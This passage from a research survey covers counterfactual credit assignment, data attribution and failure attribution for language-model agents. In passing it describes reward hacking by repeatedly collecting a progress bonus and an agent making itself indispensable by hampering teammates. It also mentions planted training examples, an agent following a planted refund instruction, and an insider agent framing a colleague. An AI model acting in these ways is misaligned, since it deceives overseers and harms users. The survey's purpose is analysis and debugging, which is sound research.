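Other attempts have had mixed results. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined OLMo 2 7B, which began to comply with some harmful requests after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the pairs that the method flagged and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a broader test of four kinds of attribution method on 25,000 fine-tuning examples. For most of the behaviours tested, with the exception of refusal, removing the top-ranked examples had little more effect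 than removing random ones.

One explanation is that some behaviours come from a large number of examples. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that altering a small part of the data was enough to teach a model each of several unwanted traits, but that filtering was less reliable against broad, diffuse ones. If thousands of examples each contribute a little, removing the top few hundred leaves enough for the model to learn the same behaviour.

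An investigator can also train a model on the flagged examples alone to test whether they are sufficient to produce the behavior. *Concept Influence* did this with a dataset of insecure code. Models trained on the full dataset had an "evil" score of roughly 1%, while those trained on the selected subset scored about 10%. The other examples had apparently been diluting the effect. A small change in the score after deleting the flagged examples would not have revealed this.

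### Whether redundancy excuses a source

Suppose a model repeats a defamatory claim that it learned from two websites. If either page alone had been removed from the training data, the model would still have repeated the claim. If that excused one website's owner, it would excuse both, and nobody would be responsible for the claim. The NESS test avoids this result by counting each page as a cause.

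The excuse works better as an objection to a remedy, because an order to remove one page would not stop the model from repeating the claim. It also depends on how much the auditor removes at once. An attacker who planted 250 examples can use the excuse for any single example but not for all 250, so an auditor should test the effect of removing everything a party contributed together.

An owner might instead argue that the model had already learned the claim by the time it reached their page. They could be right, because once the model predicts the claim confidently, the 1 − p factor makes the gradient small, and another copy barely changes the parameters. That would be preemption, and a record of the gradients during training might show which page taught the model the claim, just as a video would show whose rock hit the bottle. But developers usually shuffle their data, and it is hard to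 see why an owner's responsibility should depend on the random order of the pages.

Paying for data raises a different problem. If a developer paid authors according to leave-one-out effects, anyone could reduce an article's value to zero by copying it. Data Shapley would split the payment equally between the author and the copier. Both results are unfair to the author, and retraining would not correct either, because the trained model is the same whoever wrote the article first.

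## Rewarding steps and agents by the difference they make

Developers can also use leave-one-out effects as rewards when they train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and after each attempt, training makes some of its actions more likely and others less likely. Usually the only feedback is one score at the end of the attempt. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, quote Marvin Minsky's 1961 statement of the problem this creates: "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

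GRPO, a common training method, does not estimate how much difference each step makes. It runs the same task several times and gives every step in a run the same credit, based on how far that run's score was above or below the average. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, points out that one wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. In one software engineering setup, runs averaged about 64 turns. If every run of a task fails, GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from. This happened in 9 of the first 16 groups of runs when Fan and colleagues began training a small model on simulated household tasks.

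### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The difference reward pays each agent in a team its leave-one-out effect on the team's score G:

D_i = G(all) − G(all without i)

In the version that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2001, "without i" means replacing the agent's action with a fixed default.

Suppose a research agent can use a broad search or a narrow one. Its team answers 80% of questions correctly if it searches broadly, 60% if it searches narrowly and 50% if it does nothing. Subtracting the 50% baseline gives an average difference reward of 0.3 for the broad search and 0.1 for the narrow one. The raw scores, 0.8 and 0.6, also favour the broad search by 0.2, but they are noisier. On an easy question that the other agents can answer alone, the agent receives a raw score of 1 whatever it does, but a difference reward of 0.

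Let p be the probability that the agent searches broadly, and let b be the number we subtract. Its expected reward is

p(0.8 − b) + (1 − p)(0.6 − b) = 0.6 + 0.2p − b

Raising p by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the expected reward, whatever b is. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the broad search even if b is badly wrong. With b = 0.9, for example, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.3, and the broad search still has the higher one.

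This is why a difference reward can be a sound learning signal without showing whether the agent is responsible. Training depends only on the difference in reward between the agent's options, where b cancels out, but a judgment of responsibility depends on b itself. An auditor who saw rewards of 0.3 and 0.1 would conclude that the agent helps the team, and one who saw −0.1 and −0.3 would conclude that it does harm, although the agent behaves identically in both cases.

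The argument requires that b does not depend on what the agent chose. Suppose the trainer deletes only the agent's final message and keeps the notes it wrote earlier. If the agent searches broadly, it leaves clear notes, and the others succeed 50% of the time without its message. If it searches narrowly, its notes are confusing, and the others succeed 10% of the time. The reward is now 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for searching broadly and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for searching narrowly, so the agent learns the worse strategy.

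COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, subtracts an average over the agent's own options, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

A_i = Q(a_i, others) − Σ π_i(a′) Q(a′, others)

Here Q is the expected team score, a_i is the action the agent took, and π_i(a′) is the probability that it would have taken action a′. If the research agent searches broadly a quarter of the time, the average is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65, so the credit is +0.15 for searching broadly and −0.05 for the other action. COMA doesn't need a default action, but it needs a list of every possible action, which is impractical when each action is a paragraph of text.

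### Paying for progress along the way

Another way to help an agent learn from a late score is to reward it for progress during the task. A simple bonus can backfire, because if an agent gets 0.5 each time it opens the right document, it can keep collecting the bonus by closing and reopening that document.

In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this with potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is, and pays the agent for the change when it moves to state s′:

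F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential Φ is 0.5 while the right document is open, and 0 at the start and after the task ends. Opening the document adds 0.5, and closing it or finishing the task with it open subtracts 0.5, so repeatedly opening and closing it gains nothing. Over a whole run, every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). That total is the same for every run from the same starting point, so the bonuses give the agent earlier hints without changing which policy, or way of choosing actions, is best.

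Fan and colleagues reward progress without this guarantee. A separate model estimates the probability that each step made progress, and they add the standardised estimate to that step's credit as a bonus. They acknowledge that this can change what the agent learns. In a simulated shop, the untrained agent often bought the wrong product, so buying scored low and searching scored high. The bonus would have taught the agent to search more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another, but the fix depended on someone noticing the problem before training. With the fix, the agent's success rate in the shop was 72.2%, compared with 59.1% for GRPO alone. On the household tasks, it was 90.0%, compared with 66.3%.

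*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the final score instead of adding to it. It splits a model's response into words, phrases or sentences and rewards each piece with its Shapley value when the model finishes writing it. To score an incomplete set of pieces, it replaces the missing ones with blanks and uses the reward model, which has learned to predict human preferences, to rate the remaining text.

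Suppose a reply has a helpful sentence and a rude one. The helpful sentence scores 0.8 alone, the rude one −0.4 alone, and the two together 0.2. The Shapley values are 0.7 and −0.5. An earlier method divided the score in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which are never negative, so it would have given the rude sentence a positive reward.

Cao and colleagues prove that their way of dividing the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The rewards for the parts of a response always add up to its original score, so they change when the model is rewarded but not which responses score highest. In their tests on sentiment control, summarisation and instruction following, the model learned faster and reached higher scores than it did with a single final reward or with the attention-based method. The blanks are a weak point because a reward model trained on complete replies may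 rate text with gaps unpredictably. Cao and colleagues say that ideally the model would rewrite the missing pieces instead.

### Two agents and one job

Suppose two agents can each complete a task alone, so G = 1 if at least one of them works. As in the OR failure, each has a difference reward of 0 when both work. Now suppose that working reduces an agent's reward by 0.1, perhaps because the developer penalises long outputs. Each agent then earns −0.1 for working and would earn 0 for stopping, but if both stop, the task fails.

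| | Team score | Leave-one-out reward after costs | Shapley reward after costs | Team score after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 1 | −0.1 each | 0.4 each | 0.8 |
| Only the first works | 1 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 |
| Neither works | 0 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 |

The leave-one-out reward correctly shows that the team doesn't need both agents, since the best row in the table is the one where only the first works. But it gives both agents an incentive to stop at the same time. If one had stopped first, the other's reward for working would have risen to 0.9 and it would have continued. After both have stopped, either could earn 0.9 by starting again, but if both do, they return to the first row.

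Gradual training makes a complete failure less likely. If the second agent works with probability q, the first gains (1 − q) − 0.1 on average by working, which is negative only when q is above 0.9. If both agents cut back at the same rate, they stop cutting back when each works 90% of the time, and the task fails in about 1% of runs. After that, a small difference between the agents tends to grow until one does all the work.

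Rewarding both agents with the full team score would not solve the problem. While the second agent works, the score is 1 whether or not the first agent does, so working still only lowers the first agent's net reward by 0.1.

Shapley credit keeps both agents working. An agent gains 0.4 by working if the other works and 0.9 if the other doesn't, so it always does better by working. This protects the team if one agent breaks down, but it also rewards duplicate work, which leaves the team 0.1 worse off than if only one agent worked.

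Shapley credit can also reward the wrong choice. Suppose an agent can use a cooperative or an independent method, and its partner scores 0 alone. With the cooperative method, the pair scores 1 but the agent alone scores 0. With the independent method, the agent scores 0.8 with or without the partner. The agent's Shapley value is 0.5 for the cooperative method and 0.8 for the independent one, so it learns the method that is worse for the team. Its leave-one-out rewards are 1 and 0.8, which favour the better method. Shapley credit divides a result that has already happened, and each agent's share depends partly on how well it would have done alone. The leave-one-out reward is a better guide to how one agent can improve the result, as long as the others don't change at the same time.

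### Deleting an agent or replacing its message

Li and colleagues, whose Thinker and Solver appeared in the first section, call their version of the difference reward CCPO. Only the Thinker receives the difference. The Solver receives a mixture of the pair's score and the score it gets alone. Since the Solver always has to answer, the two agents can't both stop. Li and colleagues regard a reward of 0 for a redundant Thinker as an advantage, because a shared reward would reinforce work that made no difference.

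They also prove that subtracting the solo score does not bias training if the Solver's solo answer doesn't depend on the message the Thinker has just written. They meet this condition by generating the solo answer separately. But the proof covers only the plain difference, and they rescale the rewards before using them.

When trained with GRPO, all four models scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with CCPO than with a shared reward. Other results were mixed. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, CCPO raised one model's accuracy from 25% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. Each result comes from a single training run, so much of this variation could be chance.

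In *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration* (March 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues use a method they call C3, which replaces an agent's message instead of deleting the agent. A later version of the paper, *The Trace Is the State*, keeps the name C3 and analyzes what goes wrong when a trainer deletes an agent.

C3 gives credit to one message at a time:

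1. Run the team and save everything up to the point where an agent writes a message.
2. Have the same agent write several alternative messages from that point. This is on-policy resampling.
3. After each alternative, let the rest of the team continue to the end several times, and average the scores.
4. Credit each message with its average score minus the average for the other alternatives.

If four messages average 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their credits are about +0.67, 0, 0 and −0.67. This is close to COMA's calculation, but uses a sample of messages instead of the full list.

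Chen and colleagues prove that deleting an agent changes what later agents read. If the later agents' prompts normally include the deleted agent's message, and that message is never empty, then none of the prompts they get after the deletion could have occurred in an ordinary run. Additional runs don't reduce the resulting error in the score, which can be as large as the gap between the best and worst expected results, or zero if the later agents succeed or fail regardless.

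They measured the error on 150 mathematics problems with a team of three agents, a Reasoner, an Actor and a Verifier. For each problem, they compared the average score after several of the Reasoner's messages with the score after an empty message. In 52 cases, the Reasoner's message strongly influenced the final answer and its alternatives led to different scores. The average difference in these cases was only +0.02, on a scale where a correct answer scores 1, but individual differences were positive in some cases and negative in others, with an average size of 0.20. Some of that must be noise, because each estimate came from a small number of runs.

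This is consistent with Li and colleagues' proof that deletion doesn't bias training, because the two results concern different quantities. The score after an empty message is the same whichever message the Reasoner wrote, so it shifts the credit for all of them equally and cancels out, like b in the research example. The error matters when judging whether a message was better than the agent's usual work. CCPO can give a bad message positive credit because it was better than an empty one, whereas C3 would give it negative credit.

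In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained two-agent teams with three methods, with five training runs each. C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, MAGRPO 74.5%, and MAPPO 69.3%. MAGRPO gives every message in a run the same credit, and MAPPO uses a second network to predict scores. C3 and MAGRPO did not clearly differ on the three other tests.

The 8-point lead may depend on the tight limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per message. When the limit was 2,048, the untrained team scored 88.5%, and training raised this to 89.5% with C3 and 88.9% with MAPPO. Much of what the team learned from C3 in the main experiment may therefore have been how to fit its work into a short message. At the 2,048 limit, C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, because it reruns only what comes after the message.

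C3 also becomes less informative as teams grow. Chen and colleagues split the reruns for each opening message into two halves and compared how each half ranked the alternatives. The average rank correlation was 0.64 for chains of two agents, 0.15 for chains of five and 0.01 for chains of ten. With ten agents, the first message made so little difference to the final answer that its credit was almost entirely noise.

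The method also requires the saved record to contain everything that affects the later agents, including their memory and the state of any tools, because otherwise restoring the text will not restore the situation. Before publishing *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang surveyed 84 works in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) and found that only C3 explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages.

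Predicting the effect of a removal takes less compute than rerunning the agent. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to decide how much of each tool's output an agent should keep in its context. A learned model predicts what would have happened if the agent had kept one output in full, with the others as they were. The system saved 29% to 46% of the tokens, with similar or better success than keeping everything. But if two outputs contain the same fact, the model may rate both as safe to discard.

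### Giving both runs the same luck

When a trainer reruns an agent with a different decision, luck can hide the effect of that decision. Suppose a search agent has a 50% chance of success whichever of two queries it sends. If the two runs are independent, one succeeds and the other fails in half of all pairs, so the trainer often rewards or penalizes a query that made no difference.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this noise. A language model picks each token by combining its probabilities with random numbers. The paper's method, TWICE, reruns the episode with a different decision at one turn but reuses the original random numbers at every later turn. It ties each number to a turn, a line and a position in that line, so a longer query doesn't shift the numbers used in the rest of the run. If the new query barely changes what the agent reads,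 the second run usually repeats the first and the credit is exactly 0.

Matched pairs give the same average credit as independent runs, but the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the paired outcomes. Matching helps most when effects are small, because halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of independent pairs needed to tell whether it is positive or negative, but only doubles the number of matched pairs.

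Surio and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The table shows average accuracy on seven question sets over three training runs. CRR reruns the agent after a different decision in the same way, but with independent randomness.

| Method | 3B model | 7B model | Tokens generated in training, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 42.0% | 1.0 |
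| GRPO with more runs | 38.1% | 42.7% | 2.0 |
| CRR | 40.3% | 44.3% | 1.7 |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 46.5% | 1.7 |

TWICE beat CRR by about 2 points with the same amount of compute. Sharing the random numbers also reduced how often a decision got credit with the wrong sign, from 21.7% to 6.9%. The method needs tools that always return the same result for the same request. A fixed copy of Wikipedia does this, but a live website may not unless the trainer stores its responses.

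Surio and colleagues describe each matched run as showing what would have happened in that particular episode, which is a stronger claim than training requires. Tying the random numbers to tokens differently would leave the average credit unchanged but could change whether a particular second run succeeds. An auditor who wants a verdict on one episode would therefore have to justify how the random numbers are tied to tokens.

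### Learning to be needed

An agent can increase its difference reward by improving the team's result or by lowering the result the team would get without it. In the research example with the confusing notes, the agent increased its reward by leaving its colleagues less able to work without it.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *It Pays to Brag?* that rules for sharing credit fairly can create this incentive. In their model, a creator can reach the same kind of result by several routes, such as reusing someone else's software library or writing the code herself. They consider rules, such as the Shapley value, that share out the whole value, give nothing to people who contribute to no route, and never give extra credit for combining overlapping contributions. Under all these rules, credit depends only on the route the creator actually took.

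Suppose the creator can either reuse the library to produce something worth 1, all of it due to the library's author, or write her own code, worth 0.1. She gets no credit for reusing the library and 0.1 for writing her own code, so the rule rewards her for choosing the result worth a tenth as much. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that the loss can come arbitrarily close to all of the possible value.

A leave-one-out reward has the same fault if the run without the creator keeps the route she chose. Using the library then earns her 1 − 1 = 0, and writing her own code earns 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. A difference reward is unsound when the subtracted term depends on the agent's choice, as it does here. If we subtract the same number for both routes, reusing the library is better by 0.9. C3 and TWICE do this by going back to the moment before the decision and comparing the results of different choices. An agent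 that hides information from its colleagues would get less credit under these methods if hiding it lowered the team's score.

Doron-Arad and Mossel's solution is to divide the value equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route. The creator and the library's author would each get 0.5 if the creator used the library and 0.05 if she didn't, so she would use it. But an equal split doesn't measure who contributed what, and it comes close to the shared reward that these methods were meant to replace.

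Their results concern a creator who knows the rule and picks the route with the highest reward, and they include no tests of trained agents. An agent could also become indispensable without choosing to. Li and colleagues' proof assumes the other agents stay fixed while one learns, but over many rounds a Solver might come to rely on the Thinker and get worse at working alone. The Solver's solo score would then fall, which would raise the Thinker's reward even if its messages hadn't improved.

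Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three trained pairs to check that the Solver was using the Thinker's messages. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% in the first pair, from 53.4% to 52.0% in the second and from 77.6% to 76.0% in the third. The drops could mean that the Thinker had become more helpful or that the Solver had become more dependent. In all three cases, the trained Solver alone did better than the untrained pair, which suggests that it hadn't become wholly dependent on the Thinker. A direct test would compare the Solver's accuracy on its own before and after training.

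Trainers who use difference rewards can watch for this by recording both the team's score and its score without the agent. Suppose an agent's reward rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The team has improved if its score rose from 0.6 to 1 while the score without the agent stayed at 0.5. But if the team's score stayed at 0.6 and the score without the agent fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the team has only become more dependent on the agent.

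## Re-running an agent's trajectory to find the step that caused a failure

An investigator often has just one failed run and wants to know where it went wrong, whereas a trainer who rewards individual steps wants the agent to do better on average over thousands of runs. Researchers call the investigator's task "failure attribution", and most of them look for a single decisive step.

The usual definition of a decisive error comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) restates it. A step contains a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, everything before it unchanged, and the rest of the run going correctly. The earliest such step is the origin of the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that finding this step tells a developer what to fix, because a run may have hundreds of steps while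 "only one early decision introduces the error" behind the failure.

### Two fatal errors

Suppose an AI agent booking a trip picks the wrong date at step 2 and enters the wrong passenger name at step 6. Either mistake alone would ruin the trip. If we correct one and leave the rest of the run unchanged, the other still ruins it. As in any OR failure, no single correction turns the failure into a success, so the run has no decisive step.

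When the wrong date is corrected, the definition also lets the rest of the run go correctly, so the agent gets the name right too. This seems to avoid the problem, but it corrects two errors and counts only the first, the wrong date, as decisive. A developer who fixes only how the agent picks dates will still find wrong names on the tickets.

When no single correction can rescue a run, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the error whose correction reduces the failure most. This helps if failure comes in degrees, such as the number of tests a program fails. But if the trip is either ruined or not, correcting only the wrong date or only the wrong name reduces the failure by 0, so the two errors tie. In *DeFA* (2026), a language model compares the candidate steps and picks the one that explains the failure most directly. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent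 uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appears at step 19. The method picks step 16, which matches the human label. It can't choose between the wrong date and the wrong name, though, because they explain the ruined trip equally directly.

One error can also hide another. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), which presents a method for correcting failed runs and re-executing them to produce training data, gives the example of a tool call with an invalid argument name. Correcting the name makes the call work, which reveals that the agent had chosen the wrong tool. The method therefore allows several diagnoses of the same run.

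### From expert labels to injected errors

Who&When has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and experts marked one decisive step in each. The best judge that only read the logs named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Later methods did better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a method that found the right step 36.2% of the time on the same family of tests. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures labelled through replay and injected faults. That model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18%.

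Some of the early failures may have come from flaws in the benchmark. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that the harness, the software that runs the agents, had crashed in 26 of the 58 runs from a hand-built team and supplied a fallback final answer in 25 of those. The benchmark attributes each of those 25 failures to one of the agents, so a judge that attributed them to the crash would be marked wrong.

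The successor benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), labels failures by experiment instead of expert opinion. Its designers replay a successful run exactly up to some step, inject one error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, they keep the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks. Because the designers injected the errors themselves, they could label each failure with the responsible agent, the step and one of 18 kinds of error without guessing.

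Designers who build a benchmark by injecting errors into an agent's runs have to account for chance. If the agent would succeed 80% of the time from a certain step, a run with a harmless change at that step will still fail 20% of the time. Unless the designers repeat the run with and without the change, they can mislabel the change as a decisive error. Because they inject only one error per run, the benchmark also can't be used to measure how often natural failures have a single cause. To measure that, investigators have to rerun failures that occurred naturally.

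### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, tests one step at a time:

1. Restore the exact state from which the agent chose step k, including the instructions and all earlier messages.
2. Have the same model choose step k again. This is on-policy resampling, so nobody has to decide what the agent should have done.
3. Let the agent continue to the end.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, and compare the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the recorded run.

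Each result comes with a confidence interval. The method can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the context or swap the model, but it bases attribution on resampling.

In the refund case, suppose the agent follows the planted instruction only 30% of the time, and did so in the recorded run. If the auditor resamples the refund tool call, the agent has already decided to refund, so the refund goes out every time and the effect is 0. If the auditor resamples the decision, the refund goes out 30% of the time, so the effect is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Resampling the order lookup also has an effect of 0.7, even though the new lookup is the same as the old one, because the agent then makes its decision again and decides correctly 70% of the time.

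Resampling an early step also resamples every later one, so a harmless step can appear as important as the decision that follows it. Shah identifies this confound and addresses it with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. This is the last step where resampling could still have saved the run. The rule correctly selects the decision here, because the lookup comes earlier and the tool call has no effect.

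The selected step can depend on how many times the auditor reruns the trajectory. If resampling a late step would rescue the run 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance of seeing no rescue in 20 reruns, and the rule would then select an earlier step. If the agent follows the planted instruction every time, resampling has no effect at any step, so the rule selects no step. The auditor then has to edit the context, for example by removing the instruction.

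Two steps that cause a failure together are harder to handle. Suppose a run fails only if both steps go wrong, each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again, and both went wrong in the recorded run. If we resample everything, the run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the total effect is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Resampling the first step also re-draws the second, so its effect is 0.91 too. Resampling only the second leaves the first error in place, so the run fails 30% of the time and the effect is 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect of 0.91.

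The point-of-commitment rule selects the second step, although the first was just as necessary. Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, where a group's value is the failure rate when its steps keep their recorded actions and the agent chooses the others again. The failure rate is 0.09 if neither step keeps its recorded action, 0.3 if one does and 1 if both do. Each step's Shapley value is

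½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

The two values add up to 0.91, as they should. In Shah's simulation of this example, which also had an irrelevant third step, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, totaling 0.909.

Shah validated the method only on synthetic models like this one, whose structure was known in advance. The simulations show that the estimators recover a planted cause, but not how well they work on failures of real agents, where one decision can change the number and kind of steps that follow.

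### The chance of success after each step

In October 2026, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied a closely related idea to real failures. They restart an agent after each of several steps in a failed run and estimate V(t), the probability that it would succeed if it continued from just after step t. The loss at step t is

loss(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

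Resampling step t means restarting just after step t − 1, so in a failed run Shah's effect for step t equals V(t − 1). Subtracting V(t) deals with Shah's confound by removing the part of the effect that comes from re-drawing later steps. For the refund agent, the chance of a good outcome is 0.7 before the lookup, 0.7 after it and 0 after the decision, so the lookup leaves the chance unchanged and the decision lowers it by 0.7.

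The losses in a failed run always add up to the chance of success at the start, so each step has a share of that total, and the shares depend on the order of the steps. The table compares the methods for two errors that each occur 30% of the time. The first results column covers the example above, and the second covers the ruined trip.

| Method | Run fails only if both steps go wrong | Run fails if either step goes wrong |
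|---|---|---|
| Correct one step and keep the other as recorded | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Resample the step and run forward | 0.91 and 0.70 | 0.49 and 0 |
| Loss in the chance of success | 0.21 and 0.70 | 0.49 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 each | 0.245 each |

For the ruined trip, the wrong date accounts for the whole loss and the wrong name scores 0, because the agent had no chance left when it got the name wrong. These scores accurately track the agent's chances, but a developer who fixed only the date would still see 30% of trips fail.

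Shen and colleagues studied an agent that fixes bugs in real software. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each, solving 77 of them every time and 28 of them never. No step can lower the chance of success on a task that the agent never solves, so they used the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times. They analysed 47 failed runs, restarting each an average of 331 times.

In 17 of the 47 failures, a single drop in the chance of success made up at least half of the total loss. Shen and colleagues call these cliffs. In the other 30, which they call erosion, the decline was spread over several smaller drops. A smaller model showed the same pattern, with 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion. The assumption that one early decision causes the failure therefore fits only about a third of these runs.

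The largest drop in success rate typically came about 28% of the way through, often while the agent was still reading code. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent towards the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before that step and in none from after it. *PIVOT* (2026) describes a similar delay in travel planning, where agents wrote the visible mistake into the plan several steps after it had become unavoidable.

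Shen and colleagues also gave the logs to four language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and asked each for the first mistake. The models named the step with the largest drop in the measured chance of success in only 7 of 188 answers. They named a step in 162 answers, and in 107 of those (66%) the chance of success did not fall at that step. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. The models often chose edits, where the wrong idea appeared in the code, while the largest drop usually came when the agent was reading.

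The figure of 7 in 188 is partly due to measurement uncertainty. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest drop, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The 66% figure is more reliable because they measured the chance of success directly on both sides of each labelled step. But they generally used only 16 restarts per side, which would miss a real fall from 50% to 40% about a third of the time, so some of the labelled steps may have done a little undetected damage.

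### A repair that works at a step that was not at fault

Resampling can't reveal an error that the agent makes every time, such as misreading a certain date format. Substituting a correct action would reveal it, and several methods do this. *AgenTracer* replaces an agent's action with a known correct one. *CausalFlow* tries three corrections written by a language model and counts the step as a cause of the failure if any of them succeeds.

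DoVer, a 2025 method for teams of agents, uses the log to form a hypothesis about what went wrong. It then edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run. If the edited run succeeds, this supports the hypothesis, but other edits might have succeeded too.

If changing a step repairs the run, that doesn't show the original step was wrong. Suppose an agent converts a price at an outdated exchange rate in step 3 and adds the shipping cost in step 8. A model could repair the run by rewriting step 8 to convert the price again, even though the agent's addition in that step was correct.

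Trying several corrections also makes lucky successes more likely. If an agent would recover 20% of the time whatever the correction, at least one of three attempts succeeds 49% of the time. Canale and Soulis guard against this with placebo runs, which repeat the agent's original action. REFLECT, another repair method, inserts a message, resumes the run, and compares the result with those from a placebo message and from a repair at the wrong step.

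*CausalFlow* repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but two features of the experiment make it hard to treat the repaired steps as causes. On the two benchmarks that required web search, the researchers had a model predict whether the corrected run would succeed instead of executing it. They also showed the right answer to the model that proposed corrections, and told it not to use the answer directly. Withholding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one of the web-search benchmarks, where the rate in the main experiment was only 21.9%. A model that has seen the answer may be able to work it into almost any step, including one that had nothing to do with the failure.

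Repair doesn't require attribution either. On a set of programming problems, *CausalFlow* repaired 41.2% of its failures. A simpler method that prompted the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3%, with larger edits and without identifying any step. A developer who only wants working code might reasonably prefer the simpler method.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a retry can succeed because something outside the run changed between attempts, as when another worker fixes a broken file. It concludes that a counterfactual can test an attribution but can't prove it.

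An attacker could even cause a replay to implicate an innocent agent. Du and Chen describe an insider that sends a harmful command only if a certain colleague has sent a message, cites that message as its reason, and otherwise behaves well. Removing the colleague's message prevents the harm in every rerun, so the colleague counts as a but-for cause. Du and Chen's system doesn't blame the colleague, because it also requires evidence that an agent broke a rule.

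### Checking that the replay matches the original

All of these tests assume that the restored run begins in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption with a script instead of a language model, so that any differences would have to come from the environment or the restoration. The script followed a fixed plan in a simulated environment where tools failed at random. The researchers saved 24 states partway through the task, restored each one and compared what happened next with the live run.

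The restored copies were identical to the saved states, according to a digital fingerprint of their contents. But when tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases. At a 20% failure rate, it differed in 20 of the 24.

The environment used a sequence of random numbers to decide when tools failed, but the saved state did not record the run's position in that sequence, so a resumed run started the sequence from the beginning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position, all 24 runs matched at both failure rates.

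Comparing the restored copies with one another would have missed the problem, because all five copies of each state started from the same wrong position and so always agreed. Checking the final grade would also have missed it, because the script retried each failed tool call until it worked, so the grade never changed. A language model might change its plan after a failed call, but the experiment did not measure that.

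Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history:

- Freeze a state partway through the run from which the agent can actually continue.
- Change only the part of the history that the claim concerns, and continue the same agent from that state.
- Restore the state without any edits too, and report how closely this control matches the original run. They call this measurement a replay certificate.

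How closely a re-run must match the original depends on the claim. To say what would have happened in one particular run, an investigator needs an exact replay. To compare failure rates, the investigator only needs restored runs to succeed and fail as often as live ones. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same random seed, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls.

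They found no earlier method that reported such a certificate. Shen and colleagues, whose method comes closer than most, rebuilt each state by repeating the agent's recorded commands, compared the outputs and changed files with the record, and discarded a run at the first mismatch, which left 70 of 94 runs. This check is sensible for a study of success rates, but it can't detect hidden differences such as a position in a random sequence. It also excludes programs with unpredictable output, which may fail differently from the rest.

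Editing the history can also create a mismatch between what the agent reads and what it has done. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake, and an investigator rewrites the log to say it kept the file. The file is still missing, so the agent continues from a situation that could not have arisen naturally. The test measures the effect of reading about the mistake but not the effect of losing the file, which can be large. In a study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a clean copy of the software, and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work. To measure the total effect of the deletion, the investigator has to restart the agent from a point before it happened.

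### More than one valid answer

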